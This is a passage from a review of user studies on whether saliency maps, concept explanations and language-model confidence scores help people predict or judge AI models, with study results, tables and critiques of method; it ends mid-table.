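- **Finding a bias.** The researchers trained a network on a biased set of husky and wolf pictures, so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Ribeiro and colleagues had used a similar classifier to demonstrate LIME.
- **Learning an expert's strategy.** A network sorted leaves into two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape. They have to notice details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
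- **Understanding mistakes.** A standard network trained on ImageNet labelled pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused.

The first section described gradient maps and Grad-CAM. Three of the other methods are variations on gradient maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of 80 slightly noisy copies of a picture. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the picture changes from black to its full values, and gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the model's score changes.

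The table shows Utility scores. An asterisk marks a map that was significantly better than no map.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 242 | 240 | 241 |
| Accuracy without maps | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated map (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
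| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On huskies and wolves, the six kinds of saliency map raised accuracy by 4 to 21 percentage points. Grad-CAM helped most (p < 0.001), followed by occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034). The eight groups differed significantly overall (F = 9.19, p < 0.001).

On the leaf task, the differences were smaller but significant (F = 4.29, p < 0.001), and maps raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Gradient maps (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and integrated gradients (p = 0.03) were significantly better than no map.

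On foxes, the groups did not differ significantly (F = 1.26, p > 0.05), and no kind of map raised accuracy noticeably above the baseline.

In the fox experiment, a typical saliency map gave people little or no help, although one particular kind might have helped slightly. The six map groups together averaged 56.7%, about 3 points below the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 7-point loss to a 1-point gain. The results for each kind of map are less precise. Each person made only 21 predictions, so at 60% accuracy, luck alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. For any one kind of map, the 95% interval therefore extends at least 5 points either side of the observed difference.

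### Why the best map changed

Gradient maps were among the least useful on huskies and wolves but shared the top score on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on the size of the features the network uses. A gradient map breaks a large area of snow into scattered specks, which people may struggle to recognize as the background. Grad-CAM's soft blobs show the background much better. On leaves, the network seems to use thin veins and edges, which a gradient map can trace but a blob covers up.

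The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. The evidence that Grad-CAM was worse on leaves is also weak. People who had studied its maps averaged 82.6%, compared with 84.8% for gradient maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shift between tasks is more convincing, because gradient maps had been 17 points behind Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves.

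A designer can't choose the right map this way without already knowing roughly what the network relies on. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both tasks, and Colin and colleagues consider it the most useful method overall.

### Three explanations for the failure on foxes

The researchers tested whether the maps failed on foxes because they misrepresented the network, and found that this didn't explain the failure. They measured faithfulness mainly with a test that deletes the highlighted pixels, like the one in the breast-scan study. On the other two tasks, the least useful maps were among the most faithful by this measure. Two other measures of faithfulness predicted usefulness no better. A developer who picks the map with the best deletion score may therefore pick one that helps people less.

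Complexity was a slightly better predictor of a map's usefulness. Colin and colleagues estimated it by compressing each map as a JPEG file, because simpler images compress to smaller files. Simpler maps were clearly more useful on huskies and wolves, but the pattern on leaves was unclear. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity couldn't explain why they failed.

The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. As in the woodpecker example, a map shows which part of an image a network responds to, but not which feature of that part matters. Viewers can easily infer the feature when the map highlights snow in one picture and grass in another, but not when it highlights the ears of both foxes.

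Colin and colleagues cut out the most highlighted patches from pictures of both classes and compared them with LPIPS, a program whose ratings approximate human judgments of visual similarity. Higher numbers in the last two rows mean the patches looked more alike.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Utility of the six maps | 1.17 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Average similarity | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
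| Range of similarity | 0.24–0.31 | 0.28–0.44 | 0.38–0.41 |

Across all 18 combinations of map and task, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.75 between similarity and Utility. That is strong, but the 18 points are not independent, because the six in each task share the same pictures, network and baseline group. The comparison between tasks includes only three tasks, which would fall in this order one time in six even if similarity had nothing to do with usefulness.

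Another difference is that the husky network followed a rule that fits in one sentence, while the fox network's mistakes may not follow any simple rule. If they don't, people would find its outputs hard to predict no matter how different the highlighted regions looked.

Colin and colleagues also suggest that maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, but their figures are evidence against a fixed threshold. On leaves, the regions that integrated gradients highlighted had a similarity of 0.41, as high as for any fox map, but these maps still helped significantly. A better test would keep the network and the type of rule the same and vary only how similar the relevant features look.

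*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, considers another possibility, that the network may be partly at fault if it relies on features people wouldn't use. Fel therefore also studied ways to train networks to base their answers on the same parts of a picture as people do.

### Adding "what" to "where"

If maps fail because they leave out the "what", then supplying it should help. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, a paper by a team that included all four researchers from the earlier study, tested a way to do so. Their method, also called CRAFT, looks for visual patterns, or concepts, that a network uses for a label:

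1. Collect pictures to which the network gives the label, and cut them into crops.
2. Run the crops through the network and record its internal activations in a table, A, with one row per crop.
3. Find two smaller tables without negative numbers, U and W, such that A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, and U records how strongly each crop displays it.
4. Weaken the concepts by random amounts and measure how much each one contributes to changes in the network's output.
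5. Show the viewer typical crops for the most important concepts, along with a map of where each concept appears in the picture.

In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary saliency map only highlighted part of the picture. CRAFT identified two concepts, which the researchers interpreted as dirt and ski pants. Both are common in pictures of people using shovels.

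Fel and colleagues repeated the three prediction tasks with new participants. On huskies and wolves, people who saw both the crops and the maps averaged 94.5% accuracy, for a Utility of 1.53. Those who saw only the crops averaged 84.8%, close to the 82.5% for people who saw Grad-CAM maps in the earlier experiment. Showing people both what the model looks for (the crops) and where it finds it (the maps) therefore seems to help more than showing either alone.

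The gain shrank to 1.1 percentage points on leaves, where CRAFT averaged 86.1% and SmoothGrad had averaged 85.0%. On foxes, CRAFT's Utility was 0.87, lower than that of any of the six maps.

These results don't fit the "where, not what" explanation well. If it were right, concepts should have helped most on the foxes, where location alone was not enough, but they helped most on the task that people could already do well with ordinary maps. This may be because CRAFT's fox concepts were too vague. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to put into words, and a crop of an ear doesn't show what about the ear matters.

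The baseline figures are identical to those in the earlier study, so the researchers apparently compared new participants with people they had tested before, which weakens the comparison. Differences between the two groups could explain a few points, but hardly the 33 points that CRAFT gained on huskies and wolves.

Another way to supply the "what" is to compute a synthetic picture that makes the network respond as strongly as possible to a label. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a method for this, MACO, which Fel's thesis also covers. In a test, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, and chose the one they thought would make the network respond more strongly. They did better after seeing MACO's pictures than after seeing pictures made with an older method. The older method's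 pictures were not detectably better than no pictures. Fading out the less important parts of MACO's pictures, which adds "where" to "what", made no significant difference.

### A test by another group

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure to test CRAFT, ACE (an older concept method) and their own method, VisionLogic. VisionLogic finds the few internal features that are enough to reproduce the network's answer. For each feature, it then blurs parts of the picture until the feature switches off, and draws a box around the part responsible.

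The experiment had 465 participants after screening. The leaf pictures were no longer available, so Geng and colleagues used pictures of otters and beavers instead. The table compares the Utility scores from the two groups.

| Method and who tested it | Huskies and wolves | Leaves, or otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, Fel and colleagues | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| ACE, Fel and colleagues | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
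| CRAFT, Geng and colleagues | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| ACE, Geng and colleagues | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| VisionLogic, Geng and colleagues | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

CRAFT's large benefit on huskies and wolves did not reappear. People who saw its explanations averaged 60.5%, about 8 points below the baseline. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published variances, runs from roughly a 17-point loss to a 2-point gain, which rules out a benefit near 33 points under these conditions.

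However, the conditions differed. Geng and colleagues ran CRAFT themselves on their own pictures and showed every method's explanations as boxes, which may have removed much of what made CRAFT useful. They were also comparing it with a competing method of their own. Even so, designers cannot count on a benefit that depends this much on presentation.

VisionLogic significantly improved people's predictions on huskies and wolves compared with no explanation (p = 0.030). On otters and beavers, it was significantly better than CRAFT and ACE but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.156). People without explanations averaged 89% on that task, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.12.

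As in both earlier experiments, none of the methods helped on the fox task. But people without explanations predicted 86% of the outputs correctly, compared with 60% in the original study. The new fox task was evidently much easier, so the result provides little evidence about whether explanations can help people understand mistakes that are hard to predict.

Geng and colleagues also criticise the earlier studies for assuming, without checking, that results follow a bell curve. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so results bunch up near that limit when a task is easy. This matters more for CRAFT's 94.5% than for the fox results, which were close to 60%. Their experiment did not test Grad-CAM, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the largest benefit that Colin and colleagues found for an ordinary map.

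Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. Other researchers still consider such studies hard to scale and have begun to replace the participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make their predictions without using the explanations. So a high score from a language model doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

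## Experiments in which saliency maps did not help

In two output prediction studies besides the one with fox pictures, people did no better with saliency maps or did worse. Maps have also failed to help in experiments on assisted decisions, where people see a model's answer and can accept or reject it. In that setting, a map may do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing.

### Feedback helped, explanations did not

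*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could learn to predict the output of a program that answers questions about pictures. The program chose from 1,000 possible answers, and some of its behaviour was consistent. For example, when asked for the colour of a small object, it might give the main colour of the whole scene.

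The 280 participants came from Mechanical Turk. Each saw 100 pictures, all paired with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?" The first 50 pictures were for training and the other 50 were for the test. Some participants predicted whether the program would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

During training, some participants received feedback after each prediction, which told them whether the program had been right or what it had answered. Some also saw one of three explanations:

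- a bar chart of the program's confidence in its five likeliest answers, without the answers themselves
- an attention map, which marks the parts of the picture and the words of the question that the program weighted most
- a Grad-CAM map.

| | Will the program be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest response | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
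| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

In the last column, the most common response is the program's most frequent answer to that particular question. People with feedback did 20 percentage points better than always guessing that answer, so they had learned more than which answer was most common. With "What time is it?", for instance, they learned that the program names periods such as "daytime" instead of clock times, and which kinds of picture lead to which answer.

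None of the explanations made a significant difference on either task, whether people saw them with feedback, without feedback, or only during training.

The explanations may have failed for different reasons. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict the model's failures. A program that used only the model's confidence in its top answer was right 60% of the time, barely better than always predicting success, so the confidence bars contained little useful information for this task.

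The Grad-CAM maps contained some useful information. A program that used the question and the map was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for one that used the question and the picture. But these programs learned from tens of thousands of examples, while people had 50. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

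The study could have missed a small benefit from the explanations, because it split 280 people among at least ten conditions, an average of 28 or fewer in each. Feedback had an advantage over the explanations because it showed people exactly what they would later have to predict. Even so, groups of this size were large enough to show a clear effect of feedback but not of the explanations.

### Guessing the wrong label

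In Shen and Huang's *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), people saw a photograph and its correct label, and learned that an algorithm had mislabeled it. They then guessed which of five labels the algorithm had chosen. The other four were random labels from ImageNet's 1,000.

Half the answers came from people who also saw five saliency maps of the photograph. One was made with Grad-CAM, one with SmoothGrad, and three with extremal perturbation, which searches for the part of a picture that best preserves the network's answer. Those three maps showed the most important 20%, 40% and 50% of the photograph and blacked out the rest.

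Maps lowered accuracy in both of Shen and Huang's experiments, from 81% to 73% in the first (p < 0.05) and from 73% to 63% in the second (p < 0.01). The experiments have different weaknesses, which makes the result more believable. In the first, mostly the same people worked with and without maps, but the photographs differed, and those without maps included more easy ones. Adjusting for the mix of error types, a calculation not in the paper, reduces the gap from 8 points to about 6. In the second, different people judged the same photographs with and without maps. The 1,000 answers with maps came from only 42 people, so a few careless ones could have lowered the average.

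Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the probable cause of the network's mistake. These are the results of the second experiment:

| Probable cause | Photographs | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles something else | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| The network named another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
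| The network relied on the setting | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The "correct" label was doubtful | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Nearly all of the overall drop came from the 112 photographs in the first row. People can often guess these mistakes without knowing anything about the network. If a photograph shows a husky and the options are "wolf", "teapot", "violin", "bus" and "volcano", "wolf" is the obvious choice. Because the wrong options were random, the task mostly tested whether people could choose the label that best fitted the whole picture. Five partly blacked-out copies could easily distract them from the whole picture.

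This makes the task a poor test of whether maps help people understand a network. A better test would give people practice and use wrong options that also resemble the object, so that they could not succeed by judging resemblance alone. Shen and Huang's participants received written descriptions of the maps but no solved examples, and earned five cents per photograph. The researchers acknowledge that the five maps may have interfered with one another, and that a single good one might have worked better.

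However, the task favored the maps in one respect, because Shen and Huang, unlike Colin and colleagues, showed maps of the test pictures themselves, which could have given away the answer. People still did worse with the maps. This result is good evidence against showing untrained users several maps at once and expecting them to work out what went wrong.

### Random maps beside good predictions

Most people who use an image model can see its output, so they have to decide what to do with it rather than guess what it will be. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial of this situation with 1,058 people. Participants guessed the ages of people in photographs, and in most conditions they saw a model's prediction first. People and the model were about equally good at this task and often disagreed, so each could in principle correct the other.

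The researchers measured decision accuracy as the distance in years between a participant's guess and the person's true age. They also measured the distance between the guess and the model's prediction:

error = |guess − true age|

distance from the model = |guess − model's prediction|

Chu and colleagues call the second measure trust, but it is a measure of reliance. A smaller distance means more reliance.

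One group guessed alone, and another saw the model's prediction without a map. Three more groups saw the same model's predictions with different maps:

- **Good maps** came from the model that made the predictions. They mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the areas around the mouth and nose.
- **Maps from a bad model** came from a second network. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose backgrounds they had made lighter or darker according to the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face.
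- **Random maps** used no information from any network. A program placed a cluster of coloured blobs near the edge of the picture, usually on the wall behind the person.

Participants received a short guide to reading the maps, and the instructions explicitly asked them to consider the maps before guessing.

| | Average error in years (95% interval) | Distance from the model, compared with prediction only |
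|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – |
| Prediction only | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | – |
| Prediction and good map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | 0.4 years smaller |
| Prediction and map from a bad model | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | 0.5 years larger |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | 0.5 years larger |

Predictions made people significantly more accurate. None of the maps significantly changed accuracy or reliance compared with the prediction alone, and the maps did not differ significantly from one another.

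The random maps make this much stronger evidence than a comparison of good maps with no maps. Good maps might not help people who understand them but already know that eyes and wrinkles matter. Those people should still react when a map highlights a wall, because it suggests that the model is not using the face at all, which is a good reason to rely on it less. But participants moved away from the model's predictions by only about half a year on average, which could be due to chance. Most of them evidently took little notice of what the maps showed.

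Participants' ratings of the explanations were consistent with this result. When asked how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, they gave the good maps 5.4 out of 7, the maps from the bad model 5.1 and the random maps 4.7. Some participants did notice the problem. One wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded right.

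That participant's reasoning was sensible. The predictions always came from the good model, so ignoring a bad map did no harm. Because of this design, the accuracy results cannot show how much harm people would suffer by ignoring a map that revealed a real fault. The reliance results are more informative because they show whether people treated a strange map as a warning.

The order of the averages suggested that the quality of the map mattered a little, but a further comparison makes this less likely. When Chu and colleagues repeated the trial of random maps without telling participants how accurate the model was, the average error was 8.0 years, the same as with good maps.

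The trial was also large enough for its null result to be somewhat informative. Each group made about 830 guesses, which the researchers calculated would give a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference. The true chance is probably somewhat lower, because each person made about ten guesses and guesses by the same person tend to be alike. The published intervals suggest that adding good maps to predictions could have reduced the error by up to about 1.2 years or increased it by up to 0.4.

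Two simple changes to the display led to average errors not significantly different from those with good saliency maps. Participants who were introduced to the model as "Pat", a fallible teammate with a robot icon, had an average error of 8.0 years. The average was also 8.0 years for those who saw a range of ages instead of a single prediction, with a wider range when the model was less certain.

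Chu and colleagues also tested good maps without predictions. People who saw them had an average error of 9.7 years, not significantly better than the 10.0 years of people working alone. People who saw a written summary of the facial areas that the maps usually highlighted, with some examples, had an average error of 9.4 years, a significant improvement in the researchers' adjusted analysis. So the maps contained useful information about judging age, but people needed someone else to extract it from a couple of hundred pictures.

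### When people accept wrong labels

Two further studies asked people to judge whether an image classifier was right. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 people without special training. Each saw 30 photographs with the classifier's label and confidence score, and accepted or rejected the label. Half the participants saw everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the others saw dogs drawn from 120 breeds. The screen also showed a definition of the label and three typical pictures.

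A baseline group had only this information. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, or the three training pictures with the same label that the network treated as most similar. A control group saw maps unrelated to the classifier, as in Colin and colleagues' experiments.

Half of the unaltered photographs had wrong labels. The table shows how often people accepted the labels on these photographs.

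| Shown with the confidence score | Everyday, correct | Everyday, wrong | Dogs, correct | Dogs, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 86% | 39% | 75% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 89% | 41% | 78% | 61% |
| Extremal perturbation | 87% | 40% | 79% | 68% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 84% | 40% | 71% | 54% |
| Three similar pictures | 89% | 37% | 80% | 67% |

On everyday pictures, the maps barely changed how often people accepted a wrong label. On dog pictures, extremal perturbation maps increased overreliance, raising the acceptance of wrong labels by 9 points and of correct ones by only 4. Over all the dog pictures, including some that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier, people with these maps made the right decision 56.7% of the time, significantly below the 61.7% for those with only the confidence score. Grad-CAM users averaged 60.6%, which was not significantly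 different from the result with only the confidence score.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that a saliency map of a dog often highlights a large area of its body without showing which detail distinguishes the breed. Someone who cannot tell the breeds apart sees the dog highlighted and has no reason to reject the network's answer. Showing people similar pictures helped with everyday objects, but the dogs in those pictures looked so much like the one in the photograph that people also accepted the wrong breed.

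The study also contains one encouraging result for maps. Because the classifier would be right much more often in ordinary use than in the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the results for a realistic mix of unaltered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was 84.8% with the confidence score alone and 88.8% with the best kind of map. Much of the gain came from easy cases, where the classifier was right and very confident. In those cases, people with Grad-CAM accepted 98% of its labels, compared with 92% at baseline. But people with the unrelated map accepted 96%, so some of the improvement may not come from seeing what the network used.

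On the realistic mix of dog pictures, accepting every label with a confidence score of at least 0.50 and rejecting the others gave the right decision 81.1% of the time. People who saw the same scores did worse than this rule, whether or not they also had a saliency map. They could have followed the rule themselves, but they went against it too often.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is better known for showing that people believe a model's wrong predictions, but its evidence that saliency maps cause this is weaker. It reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the label names so that people had to rely on the explanation rather than their own knowledge.

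| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, 200 bird species | 72% | 67% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday pictures | 71% | 55% |
| BagNet, 200 bird species | 76% | 58% |
| BagNet, everyday pictures | 66% | 64% |

When people saw Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed two out of three wrong predictions, nearly the same share as of the correct ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, their experiment had no comparison group without explanations, because the labels were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge by. People may have believed the predictions simply because they assume that a computer is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues did include a group without explanations, and found that Grad-CAM raised the acceptance of wrong labels by only about 2 percentage points.

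BagNet is a network that scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores, so its map shows exactly what the prediction consists of. Even with these maps, people were hardly better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. This suggests that misrepresenting the network, as some methods do, is not the only reason maps fail to help.

In another task, *HIVE* showed participants four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible labels, and asked them to choose the map for the correct label. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, participants chose correctly 71% of the time when the model was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong. When asked instead which label the model had chosen, they answered correctly 69% of the time when the model was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong.

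The maps evidently gave people some idea of what the model's answer was, but not of whether it was correct. This helps when the task is to predict the model's output, but when people have to make a decision, it leads them to the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Even the good results are less impressive than they look because, as Müller points out, only the maps differed between the four options, so doing better than chance is an undemanding test.

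*HIVE* also tested two methods that compare parts of a photograph with typical patches from the training pictures. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this part of the study for hiding how strongly each patch matched and for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. These objections do not affect the Grad-CAM results much.

People liked having explanations even though they did poorly with them. On average, Kim and colleagues' participants said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were 6 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 11 points for a high-risk use. After seeing their scores, they rated their understanding of the method slightly lower.

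### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether saliency maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

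The clinicians assessed two patients without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the model biased by age highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

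In the age-guessing trial, people could safely ignore a strange map because the prediction it accompanied was good. This experiment covers a case that trial lacked, in which the strange map and the wrong prediction had the same cause, so a clinician who understood the map could have avoided the mistake.

| Diagnostic accuracy | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
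| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without a model. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), or by 4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) with maps. The biased models reduced it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5), or by 9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2) with maps.

The clinicians did much worse with the biased models than on their own, so they must have accepted wrong predictions that they could often have avoided. The maps recovered about a fifth of the loss, but this improvement of 2.3 points was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have reduced accuracy slightly or prevented more than half of the loss. Even at the upper end of that interval, clinicians with maps would have been less accurate than clinicians without a model.

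The finding matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that heatmaps are not enough for this purpose. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the map and what it is supposed to tell them. A clinician who sees highlighted bones must realise that the model may be estimating the patient's age, and then conclude that its assessment of pneumonia is worthless.

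### Would trained users do better?

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that these experiments mostly tested the wrong people. Crowd workers have little training in reading a map and little reason to study it carefully. Everyday pictures are also easy, which leaves them little room to improve. A specialist who uses the same system every day might learn to notice when a map looks wrong. Müller's review confirms that most studies have used laypeople and easy images.

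Carelessness among participants does not explain the results well. Nguyen and colleagues included ten check questions and kept only people who answered all ten correctly, or at least eight for the dog pictures. The maps also did more harm on the dog pictures, which were not easy, than on everyday pictures.

The available evidence on experts is mostly unfavourable to maps:

- **Doctors.** Clinicians in the trial of biased models had the medical knowledge to see that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, and the maps still did not significantly help them.
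- **Neurosurgeons.** *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad map was added. The last increase was not significant, and because the map always came last, it could also reflect having another look at the scan.
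- **Machine learning researchers.** Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 researchers on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who saw similar training pictures averaged 76.7%. These groups are tiny, and no experts worked without an explanation, but the Grad-CAM users did no better than laypeople with the same maps, who averaged 72.6%.

Müller also found that maps usually did not help specialists classify images from their own field, such as medical scans or sonar pictures of mines.

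However, medical experts are not necessarily experts in reading saliency maps. None of these studies gave specialists weeks of practice with one system and regular feedback on when its maps were misleading. There is little evidence on whether such training helps. Chu and colleagues mention earlier work on another task in which teaching people to interpret highlighted inputs did not improve their decisions when they also saw the model's predictions.

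Familiarity with a model does seem to help people predict it. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier paper on the question-answering program, a researcher who worked on such programs predicted its failures with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for a researcher from a neighbouring field. The comparison involved only one person from each field, but it is consistent with the large effect of feedback in the later experiment. People who had learned the program's habits from feedback gained nothing detectable from also seeing its maps, so neither result shows that familiarity makes maps more useful.

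The best support for defenders of saliency maps comes from professional AI developers, who use the maps for a different job. Müller describes interviews in which developers said that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model was relying on. Unlike a doctor with one patient and one X-ray, developers can look at many maps, change the pictures and run the model again.

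## Confidence and explanations from language models

A language model's confidence can reach the user as a number ("87%"), a phrase such as "I am not sure", or only a tone, which can be as assured when the answer is wrong as when it is right. The explanation is also text, usually written by the same model. Important words can be highlighted, as in a saliency map, but users of language models mostly read sentences.

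Unlike a saliency map, a written explanation can state which feature mattered, but the statement may be false. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its answer, from plausible ones, which people find coherent and easy to understand. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, so readers may be more confident in an answer than they should be.

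### Quiz teams with AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), nine teams made up of 23 experienced quiz players competed alongside 16 AI agents in two tournaments, one in person and one online. The agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. In the main test of reliance, a team first agreed on its own answer to a question. It then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and gave a final answer for points. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

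On one question, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and said nitrogen. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen, which was right, and would have lost the points if it had followed the higher score.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first guess | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
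| The better agent on each question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, unlike the participants in the income-prediction experiment, whose errors overlapped with the model's. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI have different weaknesses, so the gain is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. Every team saw both confidence scores and explanations, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

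To find out what teams relied on, one researcher watched the recordings and noted what players mentioned when they revised an answer. The analysis covers 682 revisions in which the team had a real choice and at least one available answer was right. In 375, the team adopted an answer that both agents had given. The other 307 break down as follows, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

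| Basis for the choice | Decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An agent's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear basis | 22 | 50.0% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| Confidence score | 11 | 54.5% |

Gor and colleagues conclude that confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched, although they publish no coefficient for this. They also describe choosing by confidence as little better than chance, but the accuracy in the table comes from only 11 decisions, six of them correct. The main text gives slightly different figures, 2.2% of decisions and 52.3% correct. Teams were sensible to make little use of the scores anyway, because the agents came from different builders and 93% from one could indicate a lower chance of being correct than 87% from another.

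Explanations that cited specific clues from the question reportedly led teams to abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The paper states this figure three times without a calculation, a sample size or a significance test, and doesn't specify whether 12% means percentage points or a relative increase. If the baseline is the paper's average switching rate of 68%, an increase of 12 percentage points would give 80%, and a relative increase of 12% would give about 76%.

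Even if the 12% figure were well documented, it would not show that citing evidence caused teams to switch. The agents wrote their own explanations, and an agent that can point to the right clue is more likely to have the right answer. GPT-4o rated how well each explanation was grounded in the question, and that rating alone predicted with 74% accuracy whether the agent was right. Teams may have switched because the answer itself was convincing, and might have done so without the citation.

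Players also responded to whether an explanation appeared to contain evidence. The presence of quotation marks predicted with 70% accuracy which of two explanations a team would choose, but did little to predict which agent was right. GPT-4o's quality ratings mostly predicted the teams' choices no better than chance.

Overreliance, where teams gave up a correct first guess for a wrong AI answer, reportedly occurred only 1.7% of the time. But in 604 of the 666 cases where the team's first guess was correct, an agent agreed with it. In the 62 cases where neither agent did, teams gave up the right answer 12.9% of the time. The opposite error, keeping a wrong guess when an agent had the right answer, was most common when the other agent repeated the team's wrong guess. Teams then kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases. These counts are approximate, because the totals in the paper's breakdown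 add up to 1,664 decisions instead of 1,440.

### Explaining the verdict, the uncertainty or nothing

An experiment must assign explanations at random to separate their effect from that of the answer's quality. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on fact-checking with 208 crowdworkers. Sun, who worked on the study, reports additional results in the thesis.

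Each participant saw eight claims, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics". For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could also open the two documents the model had used to reach its verdict. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim and with each other. The third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

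| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 | 69 | 69 |
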